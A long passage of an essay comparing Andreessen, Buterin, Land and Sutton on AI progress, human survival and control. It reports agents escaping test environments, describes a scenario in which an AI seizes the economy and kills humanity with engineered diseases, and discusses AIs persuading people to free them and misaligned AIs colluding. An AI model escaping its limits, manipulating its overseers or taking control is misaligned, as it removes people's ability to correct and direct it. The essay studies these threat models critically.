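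The June essay considers AI replacing all existing human labour. Andreessen predicts that output would soar, prices would drop almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would start new industries that employ both people and AI. If AI then took those jobs too, he expects the cycle to repeat. He calls the result a "material utopia". Because goods in a market go to whoever can pay, whether most people would benefit depends on them owning something or having someone to support them. Andreessen says that people own AI, but he doesn't say that most people will own much of it.

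### Deaths from delay

Andreessen calls preventable deaths from slower AI "a form of murder", which is hard to take literally. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI down intend to save lives. Someone who buys a bigger house instead of paying for malaria nets also lets people die, and hardly anyone calls that murder. But his underlying point that people will die waiting for cures is serious.

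A simple comparison shows what the argument depends on. Counting only people now alive, a delay saves more lives than it costs if:

Δp × N > L × D

Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone, N is the number of people alive, L is the number of lives AI would save each year, and D is the length of the delay in years. About 8 billion people are alive and roughly 60 million die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be 0.075 percentage points.

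The lives-lost argument against delaying AI works only if a delay would barely reduce the risk, or would increase it, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. Andreessen can ignore the risk a delay might reduce because he has already concluded that AI won't kill anyone of its own accord. A reader who doubts his argument that AI is only a tool can accept everything he says about car crashes and pandemics and still support a delay.

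A temporary delay could also become permanent. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is so useful, she argues, people won't forget about it.

Andreessen's best evidence against her is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. The example shows that a society can neglect a useful technology for decades without deciding to give it up. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, whereas AI will have no comparable substitute if it turns out as useful as Andreessen expects.

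### Survival as an assumption

Andreessen's concern for people alive today extends to later generations of humans. In his manifesto, he looks forward to "our descendents" living in the stars and lists depopulation among the enemies. He never argues that humanity ought to survive, because he never treats its survival as in doubt. He does mention "existential risk", but as the first of several names for a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

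The reason Andreessen gives for wanting more people is that they are useful. Following the economist Julian Simon, he calls people "the ultimate resource", since more people have more ideas, which create more abundance, which supports more people. If AI comes to produce ideas more cheaply than people do, this argument would no longer justify having 50 billion people, and he would have to say that people are worth having whether or not they are useful.

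Andreessen probably would say so. The manifesto says "we believe in humanity" and presents abundance as a way for people to choose how they live. It also rejects universal basic income, which it says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". Buterin similarly complains that people under a benevolent superintelligence would be pets, but Andreessen's complaint is about welfare payments. If he applied the same standard to AI, he would have to insist on human control as well as human survival.

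Marc Andreessen says little about human continuity in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto." The section "Becoming Technological Supermen" recommends technical education and practical skills, though its title sounds transhumanist. He wants machines to augment human intelligence but doesn't discuss whether augmented people might one day stop being human.

### The patron saints

Andreessen's manifesto says the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is", which makes some of the 56 "patron saints of Techno-Optimism" named at its end surprising choices. Andreessen recommends their work in place of footnotes. The list includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, whose founding text for e/acc makes no firm commitment to human survival, and Nick Land, who welcomes the prospect of machines succeeding us.

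Some critics think the philosophy is superficial. Roberts (2023) wrote in Fortune that the manifesto was more notable for its style than its substance. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology writer Molly White, went further and called e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's old impulses, chiefly greed. Andreessen stands to make money from AI, but people often sincerely believe what is in their financial interest, so his interests don't show that he is insincere. White's argument applies Andreessen's own bootlegger argument to him, and it has the same limits.

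Mother Jones took the connection more seriously. It discussed Andreessen alongside e/acc, named Land as the movement's first forerunner, and called e/acc "outcome neutral" because its fans accept whatever future technology brings. Andreessen agrees with Verdon that societies must "grow or die", that markets are a form of intelligence, and that variety is good. He writes that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution. But he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, another of the saints, saying that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that everyone is responsible for it, which is hard to reconcile with following the will of the universe.

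The best explanation is a loose alliance of people who want the same policies. The list is too varied to represent a shared creed. It includes Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons because he feared they would end the human race, and John Galt, a character in a novel. Jezos comes first only because the list is alphabetical and starts with the Twitter handles. Other investors have used the e/acc label just as freely. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put it in his social media profile.

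Andreessen knows the thermodynamic roots of e/acc, which he and Ellis discussed in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). In the same conversation, he maintained that AI is best understood as code. As long as that is true, he and Land can support the same process, since faster capitalism means better tools for people. If AI began to pursue ends of its own, Andreessen's stated values would lead him to oppose Land.

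### From manifesto to lobbying

Since 2023, a16z has mostly argued about regulation and international competition. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the main threat to startups and said American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue. In a Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) asked governments to base AI policy on "evidence, not existential angst". In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) described a dramatic shift in Washington by August 2025, from "pause AI" to "win the AI race".

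The firm helped bring about that shift. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey of the firm's investments, reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a type of political fund that can raise unlimited donations. It also reports that the firm successfully pushed for an executive order intended to undermine state AI laws. The Spectator's introduction to an interview with Land, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House.

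This camp's leaders still say much the same things in 2026. In February, Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues (2026), in *Ben Horowitz*, discussed whether anyone could or should pause AI, and Horowitz recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. In one sense it does, but rules can govern what companies do with the mathematics, just as air safety rules govern what companies do with aerodynamics. In June, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)*, whose title uses slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, talked about productivity, energy and China. Andreessen argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure, which makes sense if the main danger is having too little AI.

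### Agents that choose their own steps

When Andreessen compared AI to a toaster in 2023, most people used it by typing a question and reading the answer. Companies now also run AI agents, which receive a task and work out the steps themselves. Horowitz argued in the same February conversation that cryptocurrency is the natural money for such agents, whereas a toaster doesn't use money. A fair reply is that firms have long used software to place orders, and that a human owner is still behind each account. But human control then depends on what the owner knows and can stop, which is a much weaker claim than that people control AI because it is code.

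The strongest objection to the claim that AI is a tool is that the ability that makes an agent useful can also make it hard to control. A good agent gets past obstacles that its user didn't foresee. A security restriction is also an obstacle, and so is an off switch if it would leave the task unfinished. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to get around whatever stops it, even if nobody gives it a drive to survive, and more capable agents will be better at this. Its owner may then be unable to control it, despite having the right to.

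This has begun to happen. Trent (2026) recounts in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited agents that had broken out of OpenAI's tests and hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of similar agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November the safety researcher Paul Christiano went further, seeing a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within the same period and an even chance of disaster if development continues at full speed, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

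A defender of the tool claim can reply that an agent which escapes a test is a faulty product. People set its task and designed its training, and they can correct both. Even an escaped agent runs on computers that people power and repair. Andreessen's June essay also proposed using AI to defend against misuse, and people could use the same systems to find escaped agents. So a breakout doesn't prove that AI has desires of its own or that it will kill anyone. But the defender still has to concede that engineers must achieve control of each new system and sometimes fail. Andreessen asked the people worried about AI for a testable hypothesis. The prediction that capable agents would escape the limits people set for them was testable, and it has come true.

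Andreessen's explanation of the worriers' motives has held up better, at least in part. After Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. Trent calls the proposal a moat, a barrier protecting the leading companies from competitors. This is the same as the bootlegger argument, and a slowdown designed by the leaders might well favour them. The argument works less well against a full pause, which would hurt those companies most. Amodei himself rejects a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his reasons, which include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. Andreessen gave the same two reasons in 2023. Amodei also says that his company would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Andreessen has seen no need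 for such a condition because he thinks a tool can't take over.

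## Defensive accelerationists and why survival without control is not enough

Vitalik Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done people far more good than harm. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points out that even the two world wars were only dips in a century of rising life expectancy, and he thinks delaying progress by ten years would do enormous harm. He argues for caution about AI "with a heavy heart". But he doesn't trust markets to find the right direction unaided. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding. Buterin credits these successes to people who set out to achieve them, not to Andreessen's "techno-capital machine".

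### A new kind of mind

People who call AI just another technology compare it with the telephone or the aeroplane, and Buterin accepts that the pessimists were wrong about those. He puts AI in a much smaller class, with the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, when machines overtook people in physical strength. This comparison means that the good record of earlier inventions offers little reassurance about AI, though it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous. The comparison also fits a loss of control better than extinction, because monkeys have survived but have no say in how much forest is left.

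Buterin takes extinction seriously. He expects that after climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, civilisation would carry on in some places and could rebuild. But a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars, because unlike a virus, it could search for the people it had missed.

He expects trouble because of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. Like Häggström, he thinks nobody yet knows how to align such a system reliably. He cites a 2022 survey as showing that machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average, but the survey's questions combined extinction with permanent, severe disempowerment, so the figure includes futures in which people live on without power. He calls the argument speculative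 and says only that it deserves some worry.

The possibility of no survivors also limits Buterin's optimism. He usually expects that when one version of a technology causes a problem, the next version will fix it if people make the effort. Londoners could clean up their air after the Great Smog of 1952 because most of them were still alive, but nobody would be left to fix an AI that had killed everyone.

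### Against living as pets

Buterin asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, from Iain M. Banks's novels. The novels are also popular in the industry. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among those who say they like reading Banks.

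Humans in the Culture could live indefinitely, but most choose to die at about 400, apparently out of boredom. When a human character does something large and serious, one of the superintelligent AIs, called Minds, has nearly always arranged it. Buterin quotes Gavin Leech's essay "Against the Culture", which argues that humans need to be needed and the Minds don't need them. He therefore calls these humans pets, and he expects people to become pets in almost any world dominated by friendly superintelligence. He wants humans to keep "meaningful agency over the world".

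He says little about why a pet's life is bad, and the answer isn't obvious. People in the Culture have a great deal of private freedom. They can climb a cliff and tell the Mind not to catch them, delete the backups of their own minds, or leave the Culture altogether. They have no say in anything large, but most people today have very little say either. Leech guesses that only a few people feel a strong enough need to be needed that they would give up the Culture's comforts.

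But a pet's good life depends on its owner staying kind. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and Buterin credits such people with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. The Minds need no one's cooperation, so humans could not stop them if their plans changed. Even someone who cares only about survival therefore has a reason to want humans to keep control.

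Buterin also values agency for its own sake. His follow-up essay *d/acc* (Buterin, January 2025) describes the goal as two kinds of freedom. People should be free from interference by other people, governments or "superintelligent bots", and they should have the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives. Someone who wants only comfort and safety doesn't share this value, and no discovery about AI would give them a reason to.

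Buterin also predicts that people will end up as pets unless they act to prevent it. In *Star Trek*, powerful computers take orders from human crews. Buterin thinks this arrangement could last for perhaps a decade, because a superintelligent machine would know more and think better than the human giving it orders. Civilisations that let their machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human orders. The machines might also persuade people to free them. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

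Buterin also fears that a few humans will take control from the rest. In 2023 OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he thinks similar tools could let 500 people, or a board of five, rule a whole country. Because robot soldiers would obey anyone, a dictator could get drunk, read some insults on Twitter and invade a neighbour in the same evening. For d/acc, then, having some human in charge of the machines isn't enough, and power has to stay spread among many people.

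### Two plans that Buterin rejects

Many people who worry about AI want one international body to build superintelligence and stop everyone else from doing so. Buterin doubts that the public would trust it. In November 2023 he ran nine small polls on three platforms. Each asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade for everyone or let one group, either a company, a government or a multinational body, monopolise it with a decade's head start. Respondents chose delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven, though they were not a representative sample of the public.

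The opposite plan is to have so many AIs that none can dominate. Buterin prefers this but doubts that it would last. Ethereum's community has tried to stop any one program from running most of its network. The leading program's share fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people kept working at it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained how a small lead could turn into a takeover. Let x be an AI's power. If power grows exponentially, then:

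dx/dt = kx

A system that starts 10 per cent ahead stays exactly 10 per cent ahead. But AI systems may help to improve themselves, so that growth speeds up as they become more capable. A simple version is:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

With k = 1, a system that starts at 1 reaches 10 at time 0.9, while a rival that starts at 1.1 reaches 110. A lead of 10 per cent has become eleven to one. In Buterin's worst case, someone makes a sudden leap, such as a new algorithm, and then finds all the later improvements before anyone else does. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. Buterin thinks humans would still be pets even if many superintelligences kept each other in check.

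### Joining human minds to machines

Buterin's solution is to stop building superintelligence as something separate from people. He starts with ordinary software. Most image generators take one instruction and do the rest themselves, whereas an artist working with AI inside Photoshop can correct the picture as it develops. In 2025 Buterin described the aim as building "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots in Japanese comics that a person pilots from inside. He wanted companies to build such tools and avoid highly autonomous agents.

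Much of the industry has since moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026, a developer announced an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin replied that such systems produce "slop" today and will raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" as AI grows more powerful.

Buterin doesn't think hand-operated tools will be enough in the long run. He expects that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and that no group of humans typing at keyboards will be able to compete with it. He therefore thinks people and machines need to be more closely connected. Brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it, could cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Virtual reality and wristbands that read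 muscle signals could come sooner. Later, people might improve their brains through biology or upload their minds. Buterin calls uploading the ultimate physical defence, because making backups is easier than protecting bodies. He hopes to end with a superintelligence that is "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

He argues that this path is also safer, because an AI that gets human feedback at each step does less of the high-level planning by itself. It also gives developers something to build, while AI safety advocates mostly tell them to stop, a message he thinks is hard to sell.

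Buterin is therefore committed to human continuity and human control much more than to keeping *Homo sapiens* as it is. He calls humans "the brightest star" because they are the only things we know of that sometimes try to work out what is good and then change how they behave. That reason doesn't depend on biology, since an uploaded person could still do this, and so, perhaps, could an AI that had never been human. Buterin's praise of humanity therefore doesn't explain why such an AI shouldn't inherit the future. To rule that out, he has to rely on his other value, that the people already here are entitled to go on directing their own lives.

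### Technologies that protect people

Most of d/acc is about keeping people safe and free before any merger happens. Buterin argues that decentralised government does best where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them. He therefore wants technology to make defence easier for everyone.

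He wants to speed up technologies that deal with physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and information. He thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he favours ways for communities to live without long supply chains. For computer security, he wants more software that isolates programs from each other and more code that developers have mathematically proved correct. To counter misinformation, he likes Community Notes, Twitter's system that adds a correction to a post when users from opposing political sides approve the correction.

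His plans for disease are the most detailed, and he helps fund them through an organisation called Balvi. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, fast testing threefold, and a stronger immune response by half as much again. If R₀ is the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune, the new number is:

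R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18

An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Measles has an R₀ of roughly 12 to 18, so these measures would cut that to between 0.7 and 1, which is just about enough. With a tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, measles would still spread. The calculation also assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them.

Buterin's position leaves open who would pay for defensive technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who has also written about choosing which technologies to develop first, holds a similar view. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) welcomed Buterin's essay for bringing together ideas that people often think conflict, such as going faster and staying safe. But he noted that Buterin hadn't specified how markets would have to change. This gap matters because Buterin himself writes that maximising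 profit won't automatically lead to the right technologies. For example, clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, so no single passenger has much reason to buy the filter.

Buterin partly filled the gap in 2025 with schemes for funding public goods. In one, deep funding, jurors compare projects two at a time, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to far more projects. He conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary.

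### Liability and a pause button

Buterin's 2023 essay contained no specific plan for slowing down dangerous AI. He later said the most compelling criticism of it came from AI safety advocates. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments will have to slow the bad ones even if that upsets powerful people. Buterin answered with two proposals in *d/acc*.

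Buterin's milder proposal is liability. People harmed by an AI could sue its user, who decides what it does, and the companies that built it or offered it as a service, which are more likely to have the money. More unusually, they could also sue the owner of any equipment that the AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A laboratory that might have to pay for the damage done by a hijacked machine would have a strong reason to secure it. But liability does little about armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

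If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. At 99 per cent, a training run that now takes a week would take nearly two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures wouldn't refer to particular machines, so the bodies could only authorise all the machines or none, and governments would find it hard to exempt their own armies. The scheme wouldn't cover consumer laptops.

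This fits awkwardly with Buterin's distrust of central power. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing, and governments would compete to influence them. He could fairly reply that a body that can only shut AI down is less dangerous than one that builds and runs a superintelligence.

Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, but he still wants the extra time. In his reply to AI 2027, he wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. He favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Andreessen and Verdon both oppose that kind of delay. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

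### Whether defence can keep up

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world economy and, in mid-2030, quietly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors.

Buterin objects that only one side in this story gets to use the new technology. By 2029 cancer and ageing have been cured, so people should also be able to put sensors and air filters in their buildings. He argues that an AI already in a strong position might not attack if there were a good chance of the attack partly failing, though he doesn't claim that humans would win. His argument requires local defenders who don't answer to Consensus-1, computers that it can't break into, and a public that it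 hasn't talked out of defending itself. To help people resist such persuasion, he wants everyone to have a personal AI, loyal to its user, that analyses what a more persuasive AI is telling them.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion. He pointed out that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no loyal personal AIs to hand out. Abram Demski argued that AI would produce the defences, and that if all the best systems belonged to one coalition, they could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor one. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defence tends to stay ahead of offence, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

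Tom Davidson partly defended Buterin. He argued that a company could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, arguing that OpenAI neglects reforms that would limit its own power and hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions. Davidson also thought a six-month lead would matter little if the leader needed years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

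Kokotajlo and Demski are right that people can't rely on AI to defend them if every leading AI is hostile and they all cooperate. Buterin concedes nearly as much when he writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. To prevent that, he proposes spreading capable AI widely. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several misaligned AIs could work together against humanity and divide the spoils, so having many AIs helps only if some of them are trustworthy. The disagreement is mostly about facts, such as how fast AI will improve and how many developers will stay near the front. Kokotajlo agrees that people shouldn't assume one leading AI is the only way forward, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence.

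Buterin returned to the question of a single leader in late 2026, in an argument with Alexander about Plan C. Under that plan, safety-minded companies would gain a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he warned that this could breed mistrust among the safety-minded companies themselves. He proposed wider defences and more access to models that anyone can download. He also proposed splitting up model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, presumably so that no single holder could use them alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* also lists international oversight and cryptographic checks among his proposals.

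### A posthuman ending, perhaps too late

Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue unchanged has reason to be wary of d/acc as well as e/acc. If everyone followed Buterin's path to its end, nobody would have a human body. He can reply that the people who exist now would make the changes themselves and keep their memories and values, which doesn't happen when an unrelated AI takes over. He also wants a lot of diversity in how people alter their biology, so presumably some could choose not to alter theirs.

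His own prediction about competition makes that choice look hard to sustain. If civilisations that insist on humans giving the orders fall behind, so will people who refuse implants, and they could become the pets of their enhanced neighbours. Buterin says such divisions would be worse with AIs that operate independently of humans. That is plausible, since the enhanced neighbours would once have been human, but the unenhanced could still be powerless.

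Competition threatens merged minds too. Once the computer can work as well without the brain, the brain only slows it down, and people who let their human part shrink will outcompete those who don't. Uploading might speed up the human part, or a treaty might limit the competition. But a treaty strong enough to protect merged minds might also protect ordinary humans who give orders to machines, which would make merging less necessary than Buterin thinks.

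The merger may also come too late to matter. In July 2025 Buterin noted that the length of task AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months, a trend that would reach a whole human career in the mid-2030s. In November 2026 the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest tasks AI could complete alone at up to 27 hours. A career is about 80,000 working hours, so at that rate AI would reach career-length tasks around 2030. Brain-computer interfaces would then have under four years to go from medical devices to something millions of people think with.

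Buterin answers that AI can speed up research on the interfaces, and that a pause could buy a year or two of work at wartime urgency, which he thinks could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But the same AI also speeds up research on AI, and even a two-year pause would only move the date to about 2032. In May 2026, he and his interviewers also discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that need no implants and that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom. If the merger does come too late, people will have to rely on protections like these for much longer than he planned.

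## Land and Sutton: succession by AI as a natural process

Nick Land and Richard Sutton think AI will take over from humans regardless of what most people want, as the next stage of a process that began long before computers. Buterin, by contrast, thinks people can still decide what kind of superintelligence they get if they act in time. Land is a British philosopher who taught at Warwick University in the 1990s, had a breakdown, moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of neo-reaction, an online movement against democracy. Sutton is a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He wants people to feel proud of this succession, while Land doesn't much mind how they feel about it.

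### Capitalism as an intelligence

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as positive feedback. Trade pays for better machines, better machines produce more to trade, and each round starts from a higher level than the last. The same kind of feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, and each sound comes back louder until the system howls. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near one point. Land writes that capitalism "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

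The best guide to Land is Vincent Lê, a philosopher in Melbourne whose book *Unknown Lands* came out in 2025. According to Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026), Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, before e/acc existed, so it began as a study of Land rather than a reply to e/acc. Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* explains how the loop could escape its owners. Competition forces producers to spend most of their profits on better equipment and little on themselves. Equipment was supposed to be a means to a comfortable life, but improving it becomes the goal, and prices and profits show which improvements worked.

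Some arithmetic makes this clearer. If a mill earns a return r on its capital each year and its owner reinvests a share s of that, then after t years the mill has grown by a factor of:

(1 + rs)^t

With a 10 per cent annual return, a mill grows to about 117 times its original size in 50 years if its owner reinvests all the profits, but only about 11 times if the owner spends half of them on a pleasant life. Mills whose owners reinvest everything come to fill the economy, even if most owners would have preferred the pleasant life.

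A market like this tries out many designs, keeps the ones that work and builds on them, roughly as a learning program does. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI". On this view, computers gave an existing intelligence better hardware, and that intelligence needs people as workers, engineers and customers only until machines can do those jobs. In "Meltdown", a 1994 talk collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Land says capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The online text of the talk from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, the group he founded at Warwick with the philosopher Sadie Plant, calls man "something for it to overcome: a problem, drag".

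Land also describes capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of human resources. He seems to mean this fairly literally, since he told The Spectator that the interesting questions concern "providence and retrocausality", the latter meaning that causes come after their effects. There is no good evidence for such causes, and ordinary competition would be enough to produce a process that looks as if it were moving toward a goal.

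The economic record only partly supports Land's prediction. After more than two centuries of industrial capitalism, investment takes roughly a quarter of the world's output, and people consume nearly all the rest, either directly or through their governments. Land complained to Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, then spend the eggs on other projects instead of reinvesting them. But much of that spending is ordinary people buying food and housing with wages, which firms pay because they need the workers. Land's prediction therefore depends on AI making workers unnecessary, and on the rest of society failing to keep a share of what the machines produce.

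### Why Land doesn't try to persuade anyone

Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) traces all of Land's changes of position to a wish to attack human narcissism. Around 1988, Land thought a revolution against capitalism would do this best. By 1993, he had decided that capitalism was doing it better, because a coming superintelligence would show how limited our minds are. On this reading, Land can't easily argue that succession would be good by human standards, because he thinks people are mistaken to give those standards so much importance.

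Land also doubts that people are in a position to decide. In the 2017 essay, he argues that thinking takes time and that acceleration uses up that time, so institutions will still be discussing one change when the next arrives. When Lê said that academics keep asking whether he is "for" all this, and that he dismisses the question, Land agreed. By contrast, Verdon, who borrowed Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, tells his readers that growth is their duty.

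Land isn't neutral, though. He told The Spectator that the only agency people have left is to listen to what is happening and cooperate with it. This is advice, and it needs a reason, because being unable to stop a process isn't in itself a reason to help it. He also sounds pleased. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker report on his visit to San Francisco, says that he was delighted by what he saw there and spoke of "holy, holy, holy capitalism".

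During that visit, the musician Grimes told him she felt an urge to make the process stop and see more beauty. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". He may be right, but a sufficiently persuasive machine could convince her of that whether or not it was true. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) makes a related complaint, that a position like Land's "immunizes itself against reasons". No objection can count against such a position if it dismisses every objection as a human reflex that the process will eliminate.

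Land came closer to giving a reason on his former blog, Xenosystems, where he attacked the orthogonality thesis. He starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's version of instrumental convergence, which holds that nearly every AI will seek more intelligence in addition to its other goals. Land repeats this point in interviews that d'Ancona cites. He believes such shared goals are the only ones that last, because an AI that puts everything into becoming more intelligent should beat one that keeps serving a human purpose. Jessica Taylor, who says Land inspired many of her thoughts on the subject, also rejects the orthogonality thesis in its usual form.

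But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips also has every reason to become more intelligent first. It can copy whatever its rival does, win, and then make paperclips. Competition would erode its goal only if keeping the goal took a lot of resources, and remembering it takes very few.

Land's other argument on the blog is about a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that anyone who refuses such a pill values something more than thinking, and can't use thinking to defend the choice without contradicting themselves. But Gandhi could, without contradiction, reason carefully about what he cares about, notice that the pill puts it at risk, and decline. He would be using his intelligence to protect something else he values, as people often do.

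### His readers in Silicon Valley

Lê thinks e/acc and Andreessen have both misread Land. Andreessen describes a machine that serves people, whereas Land describes one that serves its own ends and tolerates people temporarily.

Land seems relaxed about such disagreements. He told Lê about some American communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to abolish human labour and leave everyone with free time. He doubts their theory, but as long as they recommend acceleration, he said, "I'm your brother". By the same test, Verdon and Andreessen are his allies, however wrong they are about where acceleration leads. When the magazine Compact asked Land about his influence on the technology industry, he said, according to d'Ancona, that the direction of influence "is completely the other way". In his view, the ideas come from the process, and he only picked them up early.

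### What China did to capitalism

Land is less certain than his slogans suggest that the process can't be stopped. Lê told him that all goal-directed action has capitalism built into it, in the broad sense of improving one's means through competition, so politics can only speed it up or slow it down. Land sympathised, but objected that the Chinese had been "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and that it took a century of foreign humiliation to break their hold. In Europe, capitalism got started because the city states of northern Italy couldn't agree, so an engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to its rival.

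Land thinks capitalism could be contained again. If the West collapsed and China no longer had competitors, he expects the Chinese government would lock capitalism down. He regards this as a bad outcome for capital, but someone who wants humans to stay in charge could find the same passage encouraging. Yet he also holds a belief that he compares to Calvinist predestination, that the plan has already succeeded when seen from outside history, even though it might fail when seen from inside. No event could count against that belief. His historical evidence supports a weaker claim, that the process is hard to stop while rival powers compete.

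### Sutton's four premises

Sutton reaches a similar conclusion without the demons or the time travel. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he gave this argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
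4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four premises and the conclusion.

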